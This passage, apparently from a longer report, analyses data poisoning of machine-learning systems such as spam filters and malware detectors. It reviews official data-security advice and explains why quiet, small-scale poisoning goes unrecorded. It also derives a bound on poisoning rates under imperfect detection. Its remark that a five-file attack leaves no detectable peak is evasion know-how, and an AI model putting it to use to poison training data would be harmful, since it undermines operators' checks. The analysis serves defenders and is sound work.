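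Official advice puts more weight on protecting data than on detecting poisoning by its effects. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously altered data and drift. Its advice includes recording where data came from, using checksums and digital signatures to detect tampering, restricting access and monitoring a system's inputs and outputs.

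These measures would have helped more in some of the incidents above than in others. A signature proves that a file has not changed since a trusted party signed it, but not that its content was correct. The spammers' reports on Gmail presumably came through ordinary accounts, and VirusTotal accepts files from strangers by design. Cloudflare's own system produced the faulty feature file, so a signature on it would have been valid. Provenance records would have been more useful against the false reports and the altered ransomware files.

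### Why few recorded attacks do not mean few attacks

An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, works out the cause and decides to publish. Users notice quickly when a filter blocks their mail, and a company with many angry customers has to explain itself, but nobody complains about malware that a detector has silently let through. All of the unintended faults above disrupted legitimate traffic, which probably reflects which faults become public more than which are most common.

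The same bias makes crude poisoning over-represented in these records. Suppose attackers make ten crude attempts a year and 90 quiet ones, and operators notice 80% of the crude attempts but only 2% of the quiet ones. They would then record eight crude attacks and about two quiet ones. About four-fifths of the recorded attacks would be crude, although nine-tenths of all attempts were quiet. Google could count the attempts on Gmail because they were large enough to leave a peak, but a successful attack with five files would not leave one.

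Misdiagnosis can also make these records inaccurate. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack when the cause was an ordinary fault. An operator could make the opposite mistake after a poisoning attack by restoring an old model, seeing the errors disappear and recording a fault in the new version.

A long record without any known poisoning is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an operator has made N independent updates and found no poisoning, and that its checks would notice a share c of poisoned updates. Updates in which it finds poison then occur at a rate of c times the true rate p, so the bound from the previous section becomes

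p ≤ about 3/(cN)

If perfect checks find no poison in 300 updates, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 1% were poisoned. If the checks detect only one poisoned update in 20, the same result would only limit the share to 20%. None of the incident reports gives a value for c, the share of poisoned updates that the checks detect. An operator could estimate c by planting known poison in a test copy of its training process and counting how often the usual checks find it, but the estimate would hold only for the kinds of poison used in the test.
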